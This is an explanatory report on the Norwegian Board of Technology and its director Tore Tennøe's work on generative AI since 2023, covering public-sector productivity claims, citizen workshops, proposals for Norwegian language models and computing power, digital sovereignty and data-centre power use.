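# The Norwegian Board of Technology and Tore Tennøe on generative AI since 2023

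## What the Board is and why it called ChatGPT a turning point

The Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) is a small public body that advises Norway's parliament, the Storting, and its government on new technology. It does technology assessment, which means studying what a technology may do to society so that politicians can make up their minds about it in time. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the Board's work has been on generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Tore Tennøe directs the Board's staff and often argues on its behalf in the press.

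### Fifteen members and eight staff

The government set up the Board in 1999, on a Danish model, after the Storting asked for such a body. Members of parliament cannot sit on it because nobody should give advice to themselves, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments. Under the statutes of November 2000, quoted in the annual report for 2024 (Teknologirådet, 2025), the council chooses its own questions and methods, and should favour methods that bring lay people's judgement directly into the assessment.

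That council has 15 members, mostly from universities, research institutes and companies. The King in Council, in practice the government, appoints them for up to four years and can reappoint them once. The present term runs from 1 January 2025 to the end of 2028, according to the security company mnemonic, one of whose researchers joined the council. Eight of the 15 members were new, while Sverre Gotaas, of the industrial park at Herøya, stayed on as chair. The members normally meet five times a year to settle strategy and choose projects, and a secretariat in Oslo with eight permanent staff handles the remaining work. Tennøe already led the secretariat under the 2012–2016 council, according to an older EPTA profile.

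The Board has a modest budget. In 2024 it had an income of NOK 13.1 million, nearly all of it from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries, and spent NOK 14.9 million. Its reserves fell from NOK 2.1 million to NOK 0.3 million, which the Board attributed mainly to chairing EPTA for a year and to office repairs. Its grant for 2025 was NOK 13.3 million. The Research Council of Norway supervises the Board's administration, which is meant to keep the Board independent of the ministry. That independence is limited, since the government still funds the Board and chooses its members.

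### Four voices under one name

When a Norwegian newspaper attributes an opinion to "Teknologirådet", the opinion may come from any of four sources. The council adopts the strategy and decides which projects to start. The secretariat runs those projects and gives most of the talks. For many projects, the Board also appoints a group of outside experts, who follow the work from its final design to its proposals. The fourth source is Tennøe, who writes and debates as director.

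A dispute in October 2026 shows how easily these get confused. The Board and an expert group had been working on a report about the benefits of data centres to Norwegian society. The public broadcaster NRK opened a debate on its findings before the report was available, and politicians called for a halt to new data centres. Arild Haraldsen (2026) complained in *Teknologirådets rapport gir ikke grunnlag for datasenterstopp* that the debate had no proper basis and that the finished report did not support a halt. Later that month the PR consultant Stein Jacob Frisch (2026), in *Teknologirådet bør legges ned*, demanded that the Board, which advises the Storting, be shut down. He criticised the report for using old figures from Statistics Norway. As proof of poor foresight, he cited two earlier publications that described good prospects for Norwegian industry, one on hydrogen from 2021 and one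 on batteries from 2022.

Tennøe (2026), in *Norge trenger teknologiråd*, answered four days later. He described the report as a body of knowledge that the Board had prepared with a broad expert group, and credited that group with assessing the benefits and with a forthcoming proposal on how to set priorities. He turned to what "we" think only near the end, saying that Norway needs data centres and that it must be permissible to ask what the country gets in return for cheap power and land. He did not mention hydrogen or batteries, which is a pity because a body that makes a point of advising early should expect people to check its early judgments.

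Like the press, Teknologirådet mixes up who is behind a proposal. In its annual report, it credits a set of proposals on AI infrastructure to its expert group and, a few lines later, calls them its own. This is harmless for most purposes, but when a proposal is controversial, it matters whether fifteen appointed members have adopted it or half a dozen specialists have recommended it.

### The way to the Storting

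The Board's advice is not binding, so its influence depends on whether politicians take an interest. Its most regular channel to them is the Storting's technology group, which interested members of parliament founded in 2014 because debates on new technology tended to reach the chamber too late. The group is open to all parties, and the steering committee it elected in 2021 had members from six. As the group's permanent secretariat, the Board suggests topics and organises the meetings. The four meetings in 2024 covered the year's technology trends, AI and copyright, the European Union's new AI Act, and the use of AI in that year's elections.

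A yearly trend report supplies topics for this calendar. Each winter the secretariat consults council members and other experts, picks five developments and presents them to the technology group. For example, one of the 2024 trends was the prospect of mass-produced fake content while half the world went to the polls. It led to a project, a short report, a citizens' workshop, a newspaper article and the December meeting of the technology group. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Tech Trends for the Storting 2026* (2026) kept the same format, with five trends the Storting could act on that year.

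Much of the remaining contact is less formal. The Board takes part in parliamentary hearings and meets committees, party groups and individual representatives. It also talks to parties before they have settled their positions. On 25 January 2024, it spoke to the Conservatives' programme committee about Norwegian AI models and to the Liberals' programme committee about AI in health care. The director and his colleagues gave 86 talks that year, and the Board held 13 meetings of its own, several of which were streamed publicly.

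It is hard to say how much of this turns into policy. The Board lists cases in which government or parliament later moved in the direction it had proposed, but adds that political decisions always have many sources and that long-term effects are difficult to measure. An evaluation that the Board summarises on its website rates it highly for competence, credibility and agenda-setting, but these ratings do not show how a given vote would have gone without its advice.

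### The "iPhone moment"

The Board had published a plan for Norwegian AI policy in 2018. Five years later it concluded that the field had moved on so far that it had to start again. The cause was the large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to continue and produce text, and the technology behind ChatGPT. On the page announcing its new project in 2023, the Norwegian Board of Technology called this an "iPhone moment" for artificial intelligence. The iPhone, it reasoned, succeeded because it was advanced, could be used for almost anything, was easy to handle and soon made life without it hard to imagine. Language models would do the same for AI, on four grounds:

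1. *They are general and powerful.* From a short instruction they create new content. They had already written books and music and won art competitions.
2. *They solve new tasks.* Nobody had foreseen all the things they turned out to be able to do. The Board's examples were designing antibodies and predicting how proteins fold, and it cited Stanford University for the view that the technology could alter four out of five jobs.
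3. *They are easy to use.* ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, faster than any digital service before it.
4. *They are available to everyone.* Other programs can call on them through a programming interface, and they were already turning up in Google's search engine and in Word, Excel and Teams.

But the Board also warned that the models were unpredictable and unreliable, and that every program built on them inherits these faults. They make things up, and can discriminate and manipulate. Outsiders can hardly check how they work, because the companies keep it secret. The law lagged behind. The United States had only voluntary recommendations, the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and China was preparing rules to protect socialist values and state power. The Board reported the open letter in which Elon Musk, Yuval Noah Harari and hundreds of others called for a pause in developing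 more powerful models, but did not call for a pause itself.

Of the four reasons, ease of use and availability affect how fast people adopt a technology, while generality and new tasks concern what it can do. A technology can spread within weeks without being able to do much, as a toy may, or be very useful to only a few hundred people, as a supercomputer may.

ChatGPT's hundred million users in two months showed that people were curious about it, not that they depended on it. Companies were also building the models into software people already used, which was better evidence of adoption and has held up well. By October 2026, Haraldsen could name AI as the driving force behind Norway's data centre boom, and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, as the cause of an explosion in web searches. The Board has adopted AI too. In 2024 its staff were trying out tools for transcribing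 interviews and summarising documents, and in 2026 it published 35 case studies of AI in its own work, including scenario-building and "virtual expert groups".

The phrase "available to everyone" needs a qualification, which one of the Board's own people supplied. In *Den nye bølgen av kunstig intelligens*, a set of slides from the same period, Strålberg repeats the iPhone comparison but then likens the models to electricity and notes that few have the means to build one. In other words, anyone can use a model, but a handful of owners decide the terms. The electricity comparison is more useful to a parliament, because a country may well want a national policy on its power supply but doesn't need one on a popular phone.

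The claims about capability rested on weaker evidence. Models that predict protein folding are trained on biological data for that purpose, so they show that the technique is versatile but provide little evidence that a chatbot has hidden abilities. Strålberg had a better example in the discovery that a model trained to continue text could also write computer code. Still, the premise has aged well, better than much of what was written at the time. The Catalan contribution to EPTA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found only "very shallow reasoning capabilities" in these systems. Little more than a year later, the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Tech Trends for the Norwegian Parliament 2025* (2025) opened with AI that can reason, plan and act, and suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be just a few years away. The Board has since started a project on what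 AGI, which it defines as AI that can perform most cognitive tasks at a human level, could mean for Norway. If anything, the iPhone was too modest a comparison, because the models kept gaining abilities after people had come to rely on them.

Some of the warnings have held up better than others. The statement that models "have no concept of truth or falsehood" was bold, given the text's complaint that nobody outside the companies could see how they work. EPTA wrote more carefully that autumn that the models are designed to produce what is plausible, which need not be true. Tennøe kept the stronger wording in his June 2024 talk, *Generativ kunstig intelligens og offentlig sektor*, but added that AI may be unpredictable and have goals and values other than ours, and that nobody fully understands how it works. That last worry applies even if the models don't make crude mistakes, and it grows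 more serious as they improve.

The Board's account of regulation soon went out of date, since the AI Act entered into force in 2024, but the gap it described did not close. In July 2026, *FN-rapport* (Knudsen, 2026) reported a new United Nations panel's finding that AI was improving faster than the ability to measure or govern it adequately. Three months later, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reported that the Norwegian government was still working on a new strategy for AI safety.

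### From Barcelona to twelve recommendations

While the project was under way, EPTA's members met in the Catalan parliament in Barcelona in October 2023 and published a joint report, with Tennøe among its seven editors. In its chapter on generative AI and democracy, the Board described, in the words of the executive summary, a "continuous effort to involve citizens, stakeholders and those affected" in shaping its advice to parliamentarians over the next three years.

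EPTA had also asked members of the participating parliaments six questions. Most of those who answered saw generative AI as a tool with good and bad uses, but they were more pessimistic when asked about democracy, and they often worried about disinformation. EPTA cites Norway as an example of a country whose politicians wanted to consider a language model in their own language, trained on the country's data and reflecting its values. The idea was therefore already circulating among politicians before the Board's experts formally recommended anything like it.

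Those experts had held their first meeting in March 2023. The Board's annual report mentions seven experts but lists only six: the head of the data section at the welfare agency NAV, a computer scientist, a manager from an AI company, a legal scholar, the director of the research centre NorwAI and a professor of philosophy. The seventh may have been a council member, since at least one usually joins such a group and none of the six was on the council. The result, *Generativ kunstig intelligens i Norge* (Generative Artificial Intelligence in Norway), came out on 30 May 2024 at an open online meeting with a state secretary, three members of the Storting and two of the experts.

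By then the starting point had shifted. In 2023 the complaint had been that regulation could not keep up. In its English summary of the 2024 report the Norwegian Board of Technology treats the EU's AI Act as a solid foundation for Norwegian rules and as a fresh opportunity for national policy, provided that Norway acts quickly. The summary labels the twelve recommendations as the expert group's own. They fall into three areas:

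- *Useful innovation and use:* how to organise supervision and help public bodies put the technology to work.
- *Infrastructure for AI in Norway:* Norwegian data, computing power and language models.
- *Digital resilience:* protection against false content, influence on elections and new security risks.

### "Democratic AI"

The council had meanwhile adopted a strategy for 2024–2027. It identified two trends that it expected to transform Norwegian society in those years, the rise of generative AI and accelerating climate change, and titled its work on generative AI "democratic artificial intelligence". The Board does not define the phrase in its annual report, so readers have to infer its meaning from the four roles the Board assigned itself: a radar for regulation and new policy, a driving force for AI that benefits society, an arena for dealing with AI risk, and a "democracy lab" for AI.

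The radar role is familiar from the trend reports and the technology group. The next two roles, pushing for useful AI and hosting debate, are harder to combine. An organisation that pushes for useful AI has already come out in favour of more of it, and may find it awkward to host a debate in which some participants want less. The Board can reply that its statutes require both, since they tell it to take a position on the opportunities of new technology as well as the challenges.

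The democracy lab is the most distinctive of the four and draws most on the old instruction about lay judgement. In autumn 2024 the Board held two workshops with a panel of 29 citizens. In September the panel proposed ground rules for the use of AI in the 2025 election campaign. The secretariat wrote up these rules and took them to politicians. In November the panel discussed where public services should use AI.

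## Work, public services and education

Earlier information technology mostly changed manual and rule-based work, but in its 2024 report the Norwegian Board of Technology expected generative AI to affect knowledge workers and creative professions instead. In the English summary, the Board adds that the technology can replace some jobs and automate tasks, but can also complement employees' expertise.

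### Replacing, complementing and handing over

AI can replace employees by doing a task in their place, or complement them by helping them do it faster or better while they remain responsible for it. In her early slides for the Board, Strålberg described the choice as "replacing or reinforcing". For public administration, she listed only reinforcement: a personal assistant for every administrative task, easier access to laws and regulations, and better services for citizens. Her examples from business were less positive and included IBM's plan not to hire people for jobs that AI could do.

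Tennøe also suggested in his June 2024 talk on the public sector that AI decision support can let more people make expert assessments. His example was an arrow from nurses to doctors. In this example, a nurse with a good model takes over judgments that used to require a doctor. The model complements the nurse's work, and the resulting loss of a task for the doctor might be acceptable to both in a health service short of doctors.

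Strålberg cited research on customer support agents in which beginners and the least skilled benefited most from AI. This suggests that AI can help weak performers improve within a job, but taking over another profession's work is harder because the newcomer also has to notice when the model is wrong. A doctor may catch a bad suggestion because they would have reached a different conclusion alone. Tennøe closed his talk by urging his audience to be "the human in the loop", with critical thinking, ethics and responsibility, but people can fill that role only if they are able to judge the model's answers.

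### The figures behind the case

Tennøe bases his argument for AI in the public sector on demography. By 2040 Norway will have twice as many people over 80. A finance ministry official presented the government's long-term economic outlook to the council in September 2024. According to Teknologirådet's summary, the outlook predicts competition for labour, because care work will grow but the working-age population will not. If public bodies cannot hire more staff, they have to get more done with those they have, and Tennøe asked whether AI might finally make that possible.

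He then gave a figure of "1.5 per cent, or 155,000 person-years in the public sector", without a source. The two numbers fit together if 1.5 per cent is a yearly productivity gain from 2024 to 2040. By the end of that period, public bodies could do the same work with about 21 per cent fewer people, and 155,000 person-years is roughly a fifth of Norway's public workforce. The numbers cannot describe a single saving of 1.5 per cent, because 155,000 is 1.5 per cent of more than ten million and Norway has fewer than six million inhabitants. On this reading, the figure is a scenario of what Norway would save if the yearly gains occurred, and provides no evidence that AI can produce them.

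Tennøe's other numbers, 25 per cent faster and 40 per cent higher quality, have a firmer basis. They come from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues on an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group. In the experiment, 758 of the firm's consultants worked with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On 18 tasks suited to the model, all about developing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with AI finished about 25 per cent faster, and graders scored their work about 40 per cent higher.

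The researchers also set a similarly difficult task that they knew the model handled badly. Consultants had to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Tennøe left this result off his slide, although he warned that the models hallucinate. The omission matters for his nurse, because even highly trained consultants accepted the model's wrong answers. Newer models would probably manage the brand task, but an agency still has to find out which of its own tasks they get wrong.

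A year after the talk, Norwegian ministries and agencies showed little sign of such gains. *Generativ KI i statlige virksomheter* (2025), a report by Rambøll Management Consulting and Comte Bureau for the digitalisation ministry, examined ten state bodies closely and drew on two surveys of the state as an employer. In one survey, 71 per cent of HR heads said their organisation had adopted generative AI, but in the other only two in ten employees said they used it to some or a great extent. Those who used it mostly drafted, simplified and summarised text or looked things up in internal documents. Some bodies reported saving time on routine work, but few had considered how to turn this into higher productivity or lower costs for the whole organisation.

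These findings do not refute Tennøe, since a tool that most employees hardly use cannot raise productivity much. Many bodies had restricted it to pilot groups, and others had left employees to work out how to use it. But the findings show that adoption figures are worth little. *Kunstig intelligens*, a report by Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, says the digitalisation minister declared in spring 2024 that 80 per cent of the public sector should be using AI by 2025. An agency can help to meet that target with a single pilot group. Several people also told the consultants that AI might reduce the need for specialists and strengthen generalists, which is similar to Tennøe's example of the nurse and doctor, but in office work.

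### When is a benefits chatbot good enough?

Tennøe's hardest case was a chatbot for welfare benefits, which he raised as a way to make services more accessible. The rules are complicated, and an assistant that explains them in plain language at any hour would most help people who struggle with forms. But he also named the obstacles: the Board's recurring concerns about invented answers and discrimination, historical data that are not Norwegian, and the difficulty of explaining how a model reached its answer. He asked when the bot from the welfare agency NAV is reliable enough.

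He did not give a threshold. Neither did Strålberg when she raised the same question in autumn 2024 in a podcast from Digitaliseringsrådet, a council that advises public managers on digital projects. The other guest, Kristine Aasen of the Brønnøysund Register Centre, came closest to giving one when she said that others may accept answers that are 70 per cent accurate, but that the public sector cannot yet do so.

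The accuracy requirement should rise with the consequences of a wrong answer, so no single percentage fits every case. A wrong answer about opening hours leads to an extra phone call, while a wrong answer about how much someone may earn while on benefits can leave them without their income. The requirement should also reflect how often telephone staff and web pages give citizens wrong answers today, since rejecting a bot that makes fewer mistakes would protect nobody. However, a bot may repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks, while mistakes by individual staff are more scattered.

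Tennøe wanted to embrace the AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as welfare services: human oversight, logging and an assessment of possible harm. These clearly apply to a system that helps determine who qualifies for a benefit. A bot that only explains the rules can fall outside them, even though a citizen may stop working or fail to apply because of its answer. The agency then largely decides what risk is acceptable.

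Tennøe's slides do not settle who is responsible for a bot's errors. The agency is the only sensible candidate, because the citizen chose neither the model nor its supplier, and Tennøe complained that OpenAI is closed. In practice, the agency can be held responsible only if it keeps a record of what the bot told whom, so logging would be worthwhile even where the law does not require it.

Tennøe's point that nobody fully understands how AI works is a serious objection if the agency has to explain the model's internal workings. It is weaker if citizens mainly need to know which rule applied, which facts counted and how to complain, since nobody asks a caseworker for much more. But a language model can write convincing reasons that played no part in producing its answer. It would be safer for a caseworker or ordinary rule-based software to decide the claim and for the model to put the result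 into plain words.

### A coordinator, an incubator and a problem-solver

The 2024 report's first three recommendations are about who should help agencies, because the expert group did not want each agency to work this out alone.

The group proposed that sector regulators enforce the AI Act in their own fields, with help from a central coordinator that has AI expertise and technical resources. This is sound because a health regulator understands how a wrong diagnosis harms a patient, but Norway can hardly staff every regulator with people who can test a language model. However, a NAV bot would raise questions of privacy, discrimination and benefits law at once, and each regulator could wait for another to act. The group called for a "strong" coordinator but gave it the job of assisting "as needed", which is weaker than the power to decide which regulator acts first.

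The second proposal builds on the AI Act's requirement for regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which an organisation tries out an AI system under guidance from the authorities. The group wanted a new national sandbox under the Directorate for Digitalisation, with a wider mandate as an incubator that would help the public administration develop tools as well as check them. Tennøe's example was a system that summarises responses to public consultations, a task many public bodies share. By June 2025, Rambøll and Comte found individual bodies experimenting with the analysis of such responses. This supports the case for an incubator, because without one each body may pay to build much the same tool.

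The third proposal was a "problem-solver", a network under Skate, the forum in which heads of public agencies coordinate digital services. Agencies would work together continuously on doubts they shared, including the question about the NAV bot. Strålberg said in the podcast that the network was needed because many public bodies are hesitating, more from fear of doing something wrong than from lack of skills. In 2025 Rambøll and Comte still advised each employer to discuss which risks it would accept, while the ministry helped them share experience. That advice is useful, but it leaves each agency to find its own answer, which the network was meant to prevent.

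In 2025 the government announced KI Norge (AI Norway) as a unit in the Directorate for Digitalisation, with an AI sandbox, and chose the communications authority Nkom to coordinate supervision. This is close to the group's first two proposals. The government's roadmap for technology companies, *Veikart for det Teknologibaserte næringslivet*, lists KI Norge with supercomputing and Norwegian language models as a way to encourage innovation with AI. The new director is Hans Christian Holte, who used to run NAV and so should know the benefits question well. When Stenseng (2026) introduced him in July 2026 in *Hans Christian Holte om kunstig intelligens, Nav-exit og Norges digitale veivalg*, the topics for discussion still included what a national AI unit should be.

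In a report meant as a knowledge base for KI Norge, Rambøll called for clearer national coordination, better guidance and stronger support for organisations that want to use AI but don't know how. It is unclear how much credit the Board deserves for the new unit. The AI Act requires supervision and a sandbox in any case, so the expert group mainly contributed the ideas of a strong coordinator and an incubator. None of these three proposals appears among the policy successes in Teknologirådet's annual report for 2024, signed in March 2025. In a Storting committee document, members from the Socialist Left Party and the Red Party did cite the 2024 report on AI, referring to AI's potential to revolutionise knowledge work and the danger of concentrated power.

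### The Board tests AI on itself

Staff at the Norwegian Board of Technology spent much of 2025 testing what AI could do for their own work in technology assessment. They tried assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in three phases: spotting trends and designing projects, carrying the projects out, and communicating the results. They logged each use and considered whether the tools could automate structured tasks, help with critical thinking and ideas, and support learning, according to the Board's project page.

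The result was the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Artificial intelligence in knowledge work*, published in May 2026. Its 35 case studies include the scenarios and virtual expert groups mentioned above, as well as mapping experts and stakeholders and scanning for new developments. Project managers reported the effects they perceived on reliability, relevance, legitimacy and time spent.

AI proved useful for discussing and testing ideas early in a project and for well-defined jobs such as summaries, translation and meeting notes. It had less effect on productivity, relevance and overall quality than the staff had expected. The Norwegian Board of Technology says this fits the wider research, which has so far documented only limited productivity gains. Tennøe's own office did not find the large gains that the consultants' figures on his slide suggested. But the consultants worked on short exercises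 designed for an experiment, while the Board's staff worked on real projects, where writing faster may save little time if someone then has to check every source.

The trial has obvious weaknesses. A small secretariat judged its own work by impression, and the summary mentions no comparison group doing the same tasks without AI. People are poor judges of what a tool does for them, and the consultants who trusted GPT-4 on the brand task presumably thought it was helping. The Board has a reputation for being careful about technology, so a sober verdict does not embarrass it as it would a software company. It finished the testing in autumn 2025, more than half a year before publication, and rightly calls the findings preliminary, since the models have improved a great deal since then. Even so, other public bodies can learn more from 35 logged attempts at real tasks than from another survey of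 AI adoption.

Better models may do less for legitimacy than for the other criteria. A simulated expert group may produce objections as good as a human group's, but it has no members who have to defend its advice in public, as human experts do.

### What 26 citizens wanted

Twenty-six randomly selected citizens took part in the November 2024 workshop on public services. For *Citizen Workshop* (2025), the Norwegian Board of Technology's secretariat had written three stories about possible future services: a digital companion for pregnant women, a personalised AI psychologist, and a system that predicts which young people may need help. The participants discussed the stories in five groups, each with a moderator from the Board, and filled in a survey.

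They were mostly positive, but had conditions. The Norwegian Board of Technology lists their eight pieces of advice to the authorities, beginning with strong data security and privacy. In their view, AI may supplement professionals but cannot always replace them. The authorities should use it to simplify services, start where the consequences are small, be careful with predictions about people, and give all citizens equal access. Municipalities should work together on shared solutions.

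The remaining advice, to use freed-up resources to strengthen services, is in tension with Tennøe's case. He wants AI to make up for a future shortage of workers, while the citizens wanted the hours it saves to go into better care. If the shortage is as bad as he expects, few hours may be left for improving services, and politicians who promise both should explain where the time will come from. The advice to start small supports launching the benefits chatbot cautiously, with simple questions.

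The workshop's 26 participants are too few to represent Norway, and the Board both wrote the stories and led the discussions. The workshop is therefore better evidence of which conditions people raise after thinking about a concrete service than of how many Norwegians agree with those conditions.

### Schools, children and chatbots as friends

The Board has published little about schools. Many people ask it to speak about generative AI in education, and in September 2024 it presented the 2024 report to the teachers' union, Utdanningsforbundet. None of the eight reports it issued that year was about schools, and none of the twelve recommendations concerns teaching or exams. Tennøe named education among the high-risk areas of the AI Act, which covers systems that decide admissions or assess pupils' learning. This does not help a teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay. Strålberg's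 slides cite the homework-help company Chegg as an early example of a business harmed by generative AI, but do not discuss what pupils learn.

The Board has said more about young people's lives outside school. Its *Teknotrender for Stortinget 2026* (2026) lists the chatbot as best friend, therapist and romantic partner among five trends. The Board describes the use of empathetic chatbots as exploding, with children and young people among the heaviest users. In the workshop's story of an AI psychologist, the citizens were discussing a future service that a public body would design and be responsible for, but many young people already confide in commercial chatbots that no Norwegian health authority chose.

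## Norwegian language models and dependence on foreign companies

Most of the chatbots Norwegians use come from American companies. The expert group behind the 2024 report wanted the state to build a Norwegian alternative, and four of its twelve recommendations concern the data, computing power and language models it would need. Judging the plan first requires a definition of a Norwegian AI system.

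### Four meanings of "Norwegian AI"

People often use "Norwegian AI" to mean a model that is trained on Norwegian text, built in Norway, run on machines in Norway and under Norwegian legal control, but a model can easily meet some of these conditions and not others. The National Library has worked on Norwegian models in Norway and used Google's computers to train them. *Behov for tungregnekraft for forskning og kunstig intelligens*, a report by the Research Council of Norway (Forskningsrådet) to the education ministry, describes this borrowed access as unpredictable in timing, capacity and stability. An American chatbot on servers in Skien would run in Norway and might write excellent Norwegian, but nobody in Norway would have built it or be able to change it.

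In October 2026, Tennøe wrote that a data centre on Norwegian soil is not necessarily under Norwegian control if its owner is subject to American law. Norway can tax the data centre, inspect it and set conditions for its power supply. But the American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from an American company wherever the company stores them, and Norway cannot release the company from that duty. Norway also cannot easily make the company continue a service that the US government has ordered it to stop. A hospital could encrypt its archives and keep the key, which would make them fairly safe to store anywhere. Encryption helps less with a language model, which normally needs unencrypted text to work on.

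### The case for a public model

In its English summary of the 2024 report, the Norwegian Board of Technology gives the premises of an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Generative AI takes a lot of resources to develop and lacks transparency.
2. Knowledge of the technology, and the power to decide how it works, have therefore gathered in the largest technology companies.
3. Language models need large amounts of good Norwegian data to work well in Norwegian.
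4. Access to models developed in Norway will be essential for competitive digital services, so the models are a kind of infrastructure and the state should provide them.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they also count against the plan, because the cost that concentrates power in a few companies also limits what Norway can build. The third step supports making Norwegian data available, but it doesn't establish who should train the model, since a foreign company could train one on the same data.

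The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is the weakest. The leading foreign models now write fluent Norwegian, and the Board's own staff used such models in their trial. A better reason for a Norwegian model is that public bodies could keep using it if a foreign supplier raised its prices, changed its terms or withdrew. As a backup, it would only have to be good enough to use.

The first of the group's four proposed measures is to give the National Library a mandate to make Norwegian data available and compensate the rights holders. NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* explains that developers mostly cannot train on recent books and newspapers without infringing the rights of authors, publishers and media companies. The group also warned against granting access indiscriminately. Restricting access would give Norway something to bargain with, but every restriction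 may make the foreign models that most Norwegians use a little worse at Norwegian.

Second, the state should treat computing power as national infrastructure and build stronger supercomputers in Norway. Third, it should develop and run Norwegian models as a shared national service, so that municipalities and small companies do not have to. Fourth, it should have a research institution draw up quality criteria for language models. This is probably the cheapest of the four measures, and it would be useful even if the others failed, because agencies choosing between foreign models need the same criteria.

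### The price of the dream

The technology site Digi published a commentary on the report headlined "Prisen på KI-drømmen kan bli høy" (The price of the AI dream may be high). A Digi news article summarized the proposals as more and stronger supercomputers and a "Stat GPT", a state-run ChatGPT.

The Research Council of Norway (Forskningsrådet) recommended spending at least NOK 2.6 billion on computing over five years. This covers only research and development, and running language models for users outside research would cost extra. The council expected the need for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, to grow by 40 to 50 per cent a year, which means five to eight times today's capacity after five years. Norway had paid NOK 40 million for two per cent of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland shared by ten countries, and was already using its whole quota.

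Companies and business organisations mostly told the Council that commercial suppliers served them well, with better services and easier use, and that they saw a need for a public offer only in special cases. This is a serious objection to the 2024 report. Researchers disagreed, since commercial packages often do not suit their work. So the case for public computing power is much stronger for universities and weather forecasters than for what the expert group called "competitive digital services".

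Even with this money, Norway could not match the largest companies. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes the models from NorwAI, the research centre whose director sat in the expert group. One of the larger models, NorGPT-23B from 2023, has 23 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. OpenAI's GPT-3, from three years earlier, had 175 billion. Size is a crude measure, and small models have improved a great deal, but large models have improved too.

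A Norwegian model that lags behind American ones can still summarise consultation responses or simplify a letter, and an agency can run it on its own machines when the text is sensitive. But employees may find it noticeably worse and go back to the American model. The state would then pay for two systems and still depend on the foreign one.

### Borrowing from Mistral and Llama

Norwegian developers can avoid much of the cost by starting from a model that someone else has published. The French company Mistral and the American company Meta, which makes Llama, have released models for others to download and adapt. Developers can use someone else's model in two ways, which create different kinds of dependence.

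NorLlama-3B uses a design like that of Meta's Llama, but NorwAI trained it from scratch, so Meta has no control over the model. Developers can also use continual pretraining, in which they train a finished model further on their own text. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* lists both methods for NorwAI's 2024 models built on Mistral's architecture.

Continual pretraining ends Norway's dependence on a foreign company for the daily running of a model. Once the files are on a Norwegian machine, the company cannot switch the model off or read what people type into it. But the Norwegian developers still build on the company's choice of training data, often without knowing what it was, and they have to follow the company's licence. They also depend on it for new models. If Mistral or Meta stopped publishing them, Norway would keep a working copy that grew more outdated every month. This is still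 better than depending on the company for the daily service, because an agency that loses access to new versions can keep using its current model while it finds a replacement.

Both ways leave Norway dependent on foreign chips. The company's home country also matters. One of Teknologirådet's trends for 2025 was a "digital separation" between the United States and Europe, with the EU wanting online safety and safe AI while the US abandoned regulation to secure global dominance. Norway takes its AI rules from the EU and most of its AI from the US. If an American company found the rules too strict, it could keep a product out of Europe, including Norway.

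### What the state did

Two of the government's main steps began before the 2024 report came out on 30 May. In late 2023 the government asked the National Library to find out how much copyrighted text improves language models, with a possible compensation scheme in mind. According to NTNU, the library did this in the first half of 2024 in a project called Mímir, with the University of Oslo, NorwAI and Sigma2, the national supplier of supercomputing for research. The education ministry ordered the Research Council's study on 5 April 2024. The expert group therefore started neither, though it may have strengthened both. The Research Council cites the group's call for more computing power and its proposal for a shared national service.

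The government's digitalisation strategy, which also refers to the 2024 report, promised to develop an AI infrastructure with access to foundation models (general models that others can adapt) based on Norwegian and Sami languages and society. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Summary*, from a report on language models in health care, quotes this aim and notes NOK 20 million in the 2025 budget, citing a National Library announcement about digitalisation and AI. That is less than one per cent of the sum the Research Council wanted over five years. In a later planning document, the Research Council called for 125 per cent more capacity for traditional computing by 2030, in addition to the capacity needed for AI.

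The expert group recommended this direction, but others were calling for it too. The Board's own caution that political decisions have many sources applies here.

By 2026 the argument had widened from language models to digital sovereignty, a country's control over the digital systems it depends on. In March the union Tekna (2026) commented on a Socialist Left Party proposal about digital sovereignty in troubled times. In a Stortinget committee report from the same parliamentary session, members from the Progress Party, the Centre Party and the Red Party agreed that Norway had to secure more digital sovereignty. Members from four parties also pointed out that public bodies such as Norsk helsenett, which runs the health service's network, had already built their own cloud services.

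A government minister was less convinced and, in a reply to members of parliament also published by Stortinget, saw no need for digital sovereignty as a separate goal, because the existing strategy already aimed for as much digital freedom of action as possible. The minister added that the term could mislead people into thinking that Norway should go it alone. The minister has a point, since a country that makes neither chips nor leading models cannot do everything itself. But "freedom of action" is so vague that no one could tell whether the government had achieved it. A test would help, such as whether NAV could keep paying benefits for a month if its largest American supplier closed its services.

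### Whose data centres?

In May 2024, the Board called for stronger supercomputers and also published a short report on AI's use of resources. Teknologirådet's *Artificial intelligence, scarce resources and climate change* (2024) warned that generative AI would take up large amounts of electricity, water, minerals and land. It proposed setting requirements for data centres, learning more about their environmental impact, using public purchasing power and supporting AI that helps the climate. The two publications are compatible because a research supercomputer uses little power compared with a large commercial data centre.

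A project on those commercial centres began in September 2025. Teknologirådet's *Datasentre i Norge* counted 84 data centres in the country, which used about two per cent of its electricity and already held 40 per cent of the capacity that the grid operator Statnett had reserved for new projects. A year later, Løndal, Lie and Bredin (2026) reported in *Ny rapport*, citing a draft, that connected capacity had grown from 135 megawatts in 2019 to 964 in 2026, and that data centres had reserved another 4,220 megawatts for the period up to 2035. According to the draft, their share of reserved capacity was about 47 per cent. Tennøe later said it was over 50 per cent.

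According to Tennøe, data centres do so well because Statnett gives access to the projects that are most mature. Their owners have capital and can build fast, so they reach the front of the queue whether or not Norway needs them. The expert group therefore assessed four kinds of benefit to society:

- local and national value creation
- contributions to the energy system, such as surplus heat and reserve power
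- the use of land and water
- strategic capacity and digital sovereignty

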